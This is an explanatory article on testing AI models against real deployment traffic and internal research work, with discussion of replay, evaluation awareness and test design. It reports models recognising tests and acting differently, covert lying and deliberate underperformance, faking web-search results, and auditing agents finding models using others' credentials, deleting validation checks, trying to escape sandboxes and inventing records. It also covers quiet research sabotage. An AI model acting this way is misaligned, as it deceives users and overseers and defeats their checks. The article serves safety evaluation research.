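# Evaluating AI models on the real work they are used for, including research inside AI companies

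## What does it mean to evaluate a model on the work it is really used for?

AI companies test a new model before releasing it, mostly on tasks that somebody wrote or chose to probe the model. Evaluating a model on the work people use it for means drawing the tasks from that work instead, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, the bugs engineers give a coding assistant, or the experiments a researcher at an AI company delegates to the company's own model. The purpose is to find out how often and in what ways the model will misbehave in ordinary use, preferably before anyone depends on it. The approach is new, and most of the published evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from the companies that build the models, chiefly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Those companies also hold the records that outsiders would need to check their figures.

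### Agents, tests and graders

A language model is a program that continues text, so when given a conversation, it writes the next reply. An agent is a language model with tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as an AI system whose tools let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software or messaging other agents. The model writes a request, for example to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its next request. This loop can run for hours. A trajectory is the complete record of such a session, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool responses. The model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts.

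Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. If the input is a sum, the logic can compare the output with the right answer. Grading misbehaviour takes more judgement, so a grader (a person, or another language model with written instructions) reads the output and labels whether it shows one defined fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses model graders for 20 such faults. One is "lying about tools", which covers both misstating what a tool returned and inventing a result.

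A fault's prevalence is the share of turns or sessions in which it occurs. These two shares can differ greatly. For example, if each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a fault, a session of 200 turns has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

A purpose-written test is an evaluation whose tasks somebody wrote or selected to probe the model. Williams and colleagues describe the usual pre-release suite as a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts, and prompts from real traffic that evaluators chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Even if all the prompts come from real traffic, a suite made only of hard cases does not directly measure how often the model fails in general.

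Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will judge or oversee the model's output, rather than about the task. A model can metagame without believing it is being tested. For example, during a real job, its chain of thought may turn to whether a monitor will flag the next command.

### Why proportions matter

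The deployment distribution is the mix of tasks, users, tools and settings in a model's real use, in their actual proportions. A test suite can include every kind of task in that mix and still give a wrong estimate of how well the model performs in real use.

Suppose a model fails in 2% of debugging sessions and 0.1% of all others. Its developer reasonably builds a test suite with equal numbers of each, because debugging sessions fail more often. The average failure rate on the suite is 1.05%. But if debugging makes up only 5% of real use, the failure rate in real use is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.195%, so the suite overstates it more than fivefold.

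Overstatement causes problems when the developer compares models, though it might otherwise seem harmless or even prudent. For example, a successor might halve the failure rate in debugging and double it everywhere else.

| | Debugging sessions | All other sessions | Average on the half-and-half suite | Rate in real use (5% debugging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% | 0.195% |
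| Successor | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.24% |

On the suite, the successor looks like a large improvement, with failures down by 43%. In real use failures go up by 23%.

An evaluator who knows the failure rate in each category, and each category's share of real use, can correct the average by reweighting. But this requires a complete list of categories, and it breaks down when failure rates vary widely within a category. For example, debugging may go wrong far more often at the end of a ten-hour session than it does in general. A uniform random sample of real sessions already has the right weights, even for situations nobody thought to list. Williams and colleagues think coverage then becomes largely a question of sample size, along with the separate problem of noticing misbehaviour in the sample.

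### Stakes, and where the model works

Prevalence measures how often failures happen, not how much harm each one does. A task is high-stakes when a single failure can do a great deal of harm, given the model's permissions and how hard the failure would be to undo. The same mistaken command to delete a folder does no harm in a disposable test environment but a great deal on shared storage that holds the only copy of a month's results. Stakes therefore depend on the model, its permissions and the setting together, and no one can judge them from the wording of a request.

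Anthropic had Claude score the risk of nearly a million individual tool calls made through its public programming interface, on a scale from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). A cluster of calls that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7, one that deployed fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and one that moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are a model's estimates from partial context, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. They also describe customers' agents, so the figures for agents working inside an AI company may differ.

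*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it, and external deployment as making it available to customers or the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several slightly different definitions of internal deployment, including one that allows access for a few outside experts and one from Meta that limits it to the company's own personnel.

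A company's internal version of a model can differ from the public version in ways that matter for evaluation, even when the underlying model is the same. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system, unlike an external chatbot, may be able to execute code on company servers and modify production systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies can apply their internal systems to especially valuable work, such as automating AI research and development. One model can therefore have two deployment distributions, and much of the argument for evaluating models on their real work rests on the internal one, because of its wide permissions.

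The phrase "before deployment" is ambiguous because companies can use a model internally before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, and some models may never leave the company. A test that a company finishes the week before launch comes before external deployment but possibly half a year after internal deployment. That is too late if the worry is what a model might do with access to the company's own servers.

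### Watching, replaying and re-creating

The most direct way to evaluate a model on real work is to watch the model do it. The company lets people use the model, keeps the trajectories, and has graders or human reviewers check them for misbehaviour. This requires access to live records and a monitor good enough to catch the faults. The users, tools and consequences are all real, but problems reach users before the developer knows about them, as Anthropic notes of production monitoring in general. OpenAI adds, in a post on how it measures alignment, that users and tasks change over time, which makes models harder to compare, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next.

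A company can't watch a model in real use before deploying it, but the company can keep the first deployment small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model for very long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

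In replay, an evaluator uses records of an older model's work to test what a new model would have done at the same points. The new model, which the company has not yet deployed, is called the candidate model. For example, in a recorded conversation, an engineer describes a crash, the old model suggests a cause, and the engineer replies that the suggestion did not help. The evaluator keeps everything up to and including that reply, which is called the prefix, and has the candidate write the next response in place of the old model's.

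OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. In Williams and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator samples user turns uniformly from recent conversations and generates one new response to the conversation up to and including each one. The evaluator then searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and applies a fixed grader for each known kind. The share of responses showing a given kind is the forecast of how common it will be after release. Once the model is released, the same graders run on real traffic, so anyone with access to both numbers can see how far off the forecast was, a direct check that few safety tests allow.

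Evaluators can use replay before the candidate is deployed, internally or externally. They need records of a predecessor doing work similar to what the candidate will do, and the right to reuse those records. If the candidate is an agent, it may call a tool in a way the old model never did, so the records contain no response to give it. Connecting an untested model to live systems would risk the damage that the evaluation is meant to anticipate. Williams and colleagues therefore use a tool simulator, a second language model that generates the response a real tool would probably have returned. How closely the test resembles real use then depends on how good the simulator is.

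A re-created task is a test environment built to resemble a real task or a real failure, with a similar repository, similar tools and a similar instruction. It doesn't use the original session, so the candidate starts from the beginning and works through the task its own way, which a fixed prefix does not allow. This can also be done before deployment, and it requires fewer private records than replay, perhaps only a good description of an incident. It does take labour, because somebody has to build each environment and check that the task is solvable and the grading fair. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, which gives an idea of the usual scale.

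Whether re-created tasks can show how common a fault is depends on how the builders chose the original tasks. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model. Such tests can show whether a known fault has gone away, but not how common it was, because they include only tasks that went wrong. A random sample of ordinary tasks, faithfully rebuilt, would avoid this problem but would be expensive.

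People in the field use these terms more loosely than these definitions do. OpenAI, for example, writes that it "replayed" internal environments where the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. It warns in a footnote that the model might not repeat the same action because of imperfect reconstruction and randomness. Because these environments are reconstructions of known bad cases, they are closer to re-created tasks than to a replay of representative traffic.

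### Where the idea came from

Williams and colleagues trace the idea of evaluating models on their real use to 2013 work on computational advertising, in which researchers asked what would have happened under the same conditions if a deployed learning system had been changed. To apply this idea to language models, researchers outside the companies first needed users' conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) supplied a million from a website where visitors talked to a range of models. These conversations were real but not quite ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) classes them as evaluation sessions, in which people were probing and comparing models.

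Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) came closer to everyday use with *WildChat*. They offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to collect their transcripts, and gathered another million conversations. A later, larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its daily traffic and used only the conversations from before September 2024. Even a public record of real use therefore needs some scrutiny before anyone treats it as a deployment distribution.

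At first, researchers often used WildChat as a source of hard questions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists several benchmarks whose makers picked small sets of difficult prompts from it. Sheahan and Carroll instead took a random sample, keeping the proportions of the original dataset.

By then OpenAI was already doing the same with its private records. The earliest write-up its later paper cites is a December 2025 post on the company's alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. The full paper followed in June 2026, with a public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The paper drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive deployments and some 120,000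 trajectories from coding agents used by OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, with occasional errors far larger, and presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing.

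## Why are purpose-written tests thought to be insufficient?

AI companies get most of their safety evidence about an unreleased model from purpose-written tests. Williams and colleagues argue that these tests are not enough on their own because they cover too few situations, evaluators choose tasks for being hard or alarming, and models often recognise that they are being tested. The researchers work at OpenAI and are promoting an alternative, but their paper includes enough figures to examine each criticism in some detail.

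### Too few situations

People who write tests look for faults they have already thought of. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI was not yet tracking. The model sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking".

Even known faults can lack a suitable test. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include a test set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Of the 20 faults that Williams and colleagues studied, this set gave usable figures for nine, all of them kinds of forbidden content such as hate or help with violent crime. It gave none for lying about tools, inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work. OpenAI's later system cards include tests for misleading users, so this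 gap has narrowed.

The complaint that purpose-written tests cover too little may be fairly weak for ordinary chat. Over four deployments, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic. The complaint is stronger for agents, such as the long-running model whose unforeseen failures led OpenAI to pause access. OpenAI also lists realistic research work and longer interactions among the areas where it is still extending its tests, and AI companies now use their own models for both.

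Coverage also depends on what evaluators score. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders check 16 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks with fixed scoring rules) for eight features of real interaction. None scored whether a reply helps the user to check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer. The eight features come mostly from research on how people work with computers, and the researchers accept that a different list would have produced different results.

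Their audit also found that real prompts don't solve the problem by themselves. WildBench draws on more than a million logs of real conversations, but it scored zero on six of the eight features because it only grades single responses against a checklist. Tests that replay real conversations could have the same flaw if they grade too little of what happens in them.

### Tasks chosen for being hard

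In the debugging example, a suite with too many hard cases favoured the wrong model. Something similar happened in tests of whether models help with violent crime. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in real ChatGPT traffic. The test rate for GPT-5.1 was about 200 times the real one, which is unsurprising given how OpenAI chose the prompts. The opposite trend is more of a problem, because a developer relying on the test would have thought the new model was worse.

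Williams and colleagues made 27 comparisons of this kind, covering nine categories and three successive releases. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in 16 of them. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 7 of 13 cases, about the same as chance, and replay did much better. The scoring is slightly harsh, though, because three of the six misses were for extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the hard prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the test was right in 7 of 10.

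Evaluators can partly correct for having chosen hard cases. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line between three earlier models' scores on the hard prompts and their misbehaviour rates in real use, with both on a logarithmic scale. They then used GPT-5.4's test score to estimate its real rate. Seven of the nine estimates were within a factor of about 2.1 of the real rate. The other two were too low by more than a factor of ten, and both were for categories where GPT-5.4 had given no unsafe answers on the test. A perfect score on hard prompts was therefore poor evidence that the fault was absent from ordinary use. The correction also can't replace records of real use, because it relies on them for the earlier models.

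### Can models recognise a test?

Williams and colleagues studied how recognisable tests are by comparing three sets of GPT-5.2 sessions: real ChatGPT conversations, replays of earlier GPT-5.2 conversations in which the model wrote a new response, and runs of purpose-written tests. The tests included a suite for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, and a set for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. Four others measured ability in coding, mathematics and question answering.

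The researchers then took three measurements using calls to GPT-5.2 that had no part in producing the sessions. A detector classified each complete session as real use or an evaluation. One monitor checked the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor checked for metagaming.

| Sessions | Detector classified as an evaluation | Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
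|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

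The detector's results are the most striking, but also the easiest to misread. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it wrongly classified as evaluations came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It therefore seems to have been detecting exam-like material as much as tests. An evaluator could remove some of those cues fairly easily.

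The detector also had a direct question to answer, while the model doing the task did not. On OpenAI-Proof QA the detector identified nearly every session as an evaluation, yet metagaming appeared in fewer than 1% of the chains of thought. Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. (A model might also notice and not write it down, which none of these measurements would catch.)

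The 26.8% figure for scheming tests depends heavily on one test about sabotaging safety evaluations. That test supplied around 6,000 of the 10,000 sessions, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of them. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the suite's 15 tests. If each test had counted equally, the average would have been about 4.5%, still far above the rate in real conversations.

Replayed conversations were very close to real ones on every measure, which is good evidence that ordinary chat prompts avoid most of the artificial cues. Agents are harder to test realistically because, as OpenAI warns, inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal to the model that its environment is artificial.

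### Does recognition change behaviour?

The worry is that a model will behave differently when it recognises a test, and in the worst case will behave well only while somebody is testing it. If recognising the test doesn't change the model's behaviour, it doesn't make the result less accurate.

Experiments suggest that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions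 became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the chain of thought, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised they were being tested.

Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a similar admission in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. In some scenarios, Anthropic's models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers currently believe.

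Williams and colleagues' monitors also rated how strongly metagaming had influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations, mostly because metagaming is so rare in real use. If sessions without metagaming scored zero, the average for sessions with it would be about 82 in scheming tests and 67 in real conversations. When a model does metagame during real work, it may therefore influence the model's decisions nearly as much as in the scheming tests. But these ratings are one model's judgements after reading the text, which are weaker evidence than an experiment that edits the chain of thought.

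None of this shows that models behave better when they recognise a test. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI points out that a model can correctly identify an alignment test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards. For example, it may think the test rewards following every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found what appears to be a case of a test misrepresenting how models behave in real work. They compared six models' behaviour on an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in comparable moments of real work. All six did worse on the test, the opposite of what would be expected if they had been putting on good behaviour for it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan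 cuándo los evalúan* (2026), success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower on the test than in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Overall, they respected the warning in 46.1% of test runs. They did so in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their material. A model looking for planted instructions could easily mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

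Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. This is compatible with the 2025 experiment on covert actions if the models in that experiment usually guessed that the examiners wanted honesty, but nobody appears to have tested that explanation.

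OpenAI later summarised the result in a post on how it measures alignment, saying that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. It adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong failure rates. The ranking covers only six models, and the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

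If a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is in real use, a developer can't treat the score as a worst case. When the test makes the model look worse than it is, the developer may spend months training away a fault that real users rarely encounter, or may only teach the model to recognise that kind of test.

Models can also suspect a test when the task is real. In the same study, models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the matched real cases, as Infobae reports. Even the rates for real cases are far above the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT conversations, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and ways of measuring differ. A genuine warning in the middle of a coding job may look staged, and the same may often be true of other situations that matter for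 safety. If so, using real work would reduce evaluation awareness least in the cases where evaluators most want to remove it.

### The model and the software around it

Vishwarupe and colleagues raise a more general objection, which would apply even if models never recognised tests. They argue that testing a model alone can't support claims about how it behaves in deployment, because its behaviour there also depends on the setting and the scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model, including its standing instructions, memory, tools and user interface.

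The paper's example is a medical assistant. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and shows its first reply. Another uses the same model, but its software makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything. The two systems respond differently to a question about a drug interaction, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. The paper writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold (the software around the model) and C is the context, such as the users and the oversight. M alone determines B only if S and C are fixed or make no difference.

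A scaffold's effect can differ between models, so a developer cannot measure it once and apply the same correction to every model. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models under four scaffolds and collected 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffold had produced each transcript scored how well the replies helped a user to check them, from 0 to 2. A scaffold with explicit instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Meta's Llama-4-Scout responded only weakly and did best with the plain chatbot set-up.

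This experiment was small, with about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffold if the researchers divided them evenly, and it tested a fairly mild property. It can't show how large such effects are for something like destructive actions by an agent, but it does show that a scaffold's effect on one model may not carry over to another. Evaluators therefore need to test the combination that people will use.

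But they could do this with invented tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves propose comparing models within fixed scaffolds. Their argument is a reason not to test a model without its normal software, and it would apply equally to replaying real conversations that way.

### What purpose-written tests do better

Williams and colleagues still consider purpose-written tests crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks. In their example, if a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A test writer can create the situation deliberately. For example, they can leave somebody else's password in a file, block the permitted way of finishing a job, and see whether the agent uses the password.

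Some failures are also too harmful to risk in live use. OpenAI gives auditing agents a great deal of computing power to search for such failures by changing the tasks and environments and watching how the model responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to escape isolated environments to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show what conditions bring about the behaviour and whether the safeguards would detect and contain it, but it can't measure how common the behaviour is, because the auditing agents are trying to cause it.

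The other main advantage of purpose-written tests is that they can be repeated exactly. A developer can give successive models the same tasks, tools and starting files, and check whether an old fault has returned. Results from real use are much less steady. Williams and colleagues found that for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's period of deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the standing instructions during deployment may explain some of this. Replaying a fixed set of recorded conversations would also remove much of the variation. However, an agent's recorded session often depends on outside systems that have since changed, while a test writer can restore an invented environment to the same state every time.

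A written test also lets researchers change one detail and see what follows. In one experiment in its post on metagaming, OpenAI told a model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. During training, reasoning about being in an evaluation increased only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to underperform. Real traffic would rarely contain two cases that differ in only one detail. Hsu and Arnesen likewise needed a written test to show that the model's idea of the objective affected its behaviour.

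Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that developers need to be able to compare models across companies, but they think current practice often puts this ahead of measuring the right thing. A test can also stay the same while models become more likely to recognise it as a test. During one part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test runs in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. thezvi's November 2026 review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. When a newer model scores differently on an old test, the developer therefore has to work out how much of the change comes from the model's general behaviour and how much from its recognising the test.

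Anthropic has tried to make written tests more like real work while keeping the control they give testers. Business Standard reports that the company now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This should remove some of the artificial cues, but Anthropic doesn't consider greater realism enough on its own.

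## Which real workloads matter most, and what records do they leave?

To test a new model on real work, an AI company can draw on what the public does with its models or on the research and engineering that its own staff delegate to them. The staff are a much smaller group, but they get the new model earlier and often give it access to more sensitive systems.

### Why start inside the company?

*AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that the most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies developing them. In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explained why this matters in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It compares the usual pre-release testing to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the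 company. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR therefore asks companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

Evaluating a model on real work mainly helps detect unintended goals, because it can show how an agent behaves when a researcher gives it a normal job. It doesn't test whether the company's security would stop a thief. METR's argument also doesn't specify which tasks to use, so a company could meet METR's minimum with purpose-written tests alone, as long as it ran them early enough.

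The stronger reason to use internal research tasks is that models are helping to build and check their successors. Suppose an agent writes a script to score a new model's answers, and the script silently skips any answer it can't parse. If the worst answers also tend to be badly formatted, the new model will look safer than it is. The company may then deploy the model based on that score, and staff may ask it to write the next scoring script. A bug like this can distort every later decision that relies on the score, whereas a bad answer in a chat usually harms one person.

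An ordinary mistake could cause this, but a model could also do it deliberately. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes undramatic forms such sabotage could take, such as altering some numbers, burying inconvenient results or steering researchers towards false leads. The article says this is more likely to come from a model trying too hard to follow its instructions than from any wish to do harm. Either way it would be hard to catch, because researchers don't know in advance what the right result is.

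Williams and colleagues tried deployment simulation on the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use for two reasons. They consider it essential to assess a model's risks, especially misalignment, before internal deployment. They also wanted a hard test of the method, and long coding sessions with many tools are much harder to simulate than chats.

### How much of the work do models do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

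Shares like these depend heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders had earlier put Claude's share at 90% or more, but Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, doubted that this was true at the time in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Anthropic now explains that the higher figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged for production use. Scripts matter a great deal for research, because a throwaway script that analyses an experiment can determine what the researchers conclude even if it never enters the shared codebase.

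Anthropic also has Claude check proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's public website. A model may overlook the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. Anthropic says human review has itself become a bottleneck, so human reviewers can't easily catch what Claude misses.

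The amount of code doesn't show how closely people direct the work, so Anthropic created an index that rates research and development tasks by how much of the work its AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did not operate fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

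Around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a million decisions would occur about a thousand times a month. OpenAI has disclosed less about its scale. According to Transformer, it increased the share of computing power that goes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, but the current share can't be calculated without a starting figure. All of these figures come from the companies themselves.

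In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A careless agent with the same access could have done a lot of damage, so evaluators would want sessions like this in their sample.

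### Why not start with the public?

Far more people use the public versions of these models, and for a much wider range of purposes. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025), software development made up more than a third of Claude use worldwide in September 2025, while education and science were becoming more prominent. Coding was the largest single use, but a test based only on coding sessions would miss all the others.

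An evaluation on internal work would also miss some serious harms. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, their grader found GPT-5.4 reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. This is rare, but a hundred million turns would include about 5,200 cases. An engineer debugging a training run will hardly ever prompt this kind of failure, so even a perfect evaluation on internal work would be unlikely to detect it.

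Internal work is also a narrow sample of what agents do. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal use reflects its own researchers' workflows, so findings may not carry over to other settings. For example, a model might seem careful because staff give it unusually precise instructions, but do worse for customers who don't.

These habits can change quickly too. If Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work in February and 26% in August, the February sessions mostly show people directing the model closely. They would be poor evidence of how the next model behaves when staff give it a whole task and come back later.

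There is a strong case for testing a model on internal work first, because staff will use it before the public does, and their sessions are the best evidence about failures that could corrupt the company's own research. Public conversations are also worth testing on, because they are better evidence about everyday harms to large numbers of people, and the company still has time to replay them before release.

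### What do the records contain?

Both kinds of work leave several types of record. The table also includes training transcripts and incident files, which can help evaluators even though they are not samples of ordinary work.

| Record | What it contains | What is missing | Who holds it | Workload it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats from users who allow reuse | Messages, replies, reasoning and tool use | Users who refuse, and often business customers | The company running the chatbot | Everyday public use |
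| Staff coding-agent trajectories | Instructions, reasoning, tool calls and responses | Discussions outside the session, and often what became of the result | The AI company | Internal research and engineering |
| Training transcripts | A new model's attempts at its training tasks | Ordinary users and the proportions of real use | The AI company | The training tasks |
| Repository snapshots | A project's code and files at one moment | Live services, outside data and the agent's actions | The project's owner, or anyone if the project is public | Coding work on that project |
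| Logs of tool calls and responses | Requests to tools and what the tools returned | Often the reason for the call, and the system behind the tool | Usually the company running the agent | Whatever work the agents were doing |
| Incident files | Transcripts and findings from known failures | Ordinary sessions without a failure | The AI company, and sometimes outside investigators | Known failures |
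| Donated coding sessions | Prompts, replies, tool calls and sometimes reasoning | Developers who don't volunteer | Whoever collects them, or anyone if published | Volunteers' coding |
| Public chat datasets | Messages and replies | Recent use and most work with tools | Anyone | Older chatbot use |
| Public logs of coding agents | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and responses | Private projects | Anyone | Coding on public projects |

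### Whose chats can an evaluator use?

Companies don't study all their chat traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats and conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and products that developers build on OpenAI's models. They also left out all conversations with attached files, such as questions about an uploaded contract, because their software couldn't process them. They accept that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. People who don't let OpenAI use their data this way may discuss more sensitive matters, but the researchers can't tell from this sample.

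About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from two weeks in March 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.4. That sample is large enough to measure fairly rare faults during those weeks, but it covers too short a period to show how people's use of the model changes over a year.

How long a company keeps its records can also limit what an evaluator can study. As of January 2026, Anthropic kept data from its coding agent, Claude Code, for five years if users allowed reuse and for 30 days if they didn't, according to *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026). An evaluator studying changes over a year would therefore have to rely on data from users who allowed reuse.

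Public chat datasets are easy to access but often out of date. The WildChat conversations that Williams and colleagues tried as a substitute for private records come from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People ask for what they think a model can do, and few would have asked those models to spend hours fixing a codebase.

### What do AI companies keep about their own work?

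Williams and colleagues used a uniform sample of about 120,000 staff trajectories, but only from sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. This restriction could bias the sample. For example, a session that depends on a live training run may be harder to preserve than an ordinary bug fix, so the sample may underrepresent some of the most important research work.

A trajectory also leaves out much of the work around it. A researcher might choose an experiment in a meeting, give an agent part of it, and discuss the result with colleagues later. The trajectory alone may not show whether the agent solved the right problem or whether anyone relied on its answer. Anthropic's automation index drew on wider internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

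Unlike records of past use, training transcripts can show a new model's own behaviour before anyone has used it for real work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout this process and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. But developers choose training tasks to teach the model, so the share of attempts that go wrong in training does not predict the share in real use. The model is also still changing while it produces the transcripts.

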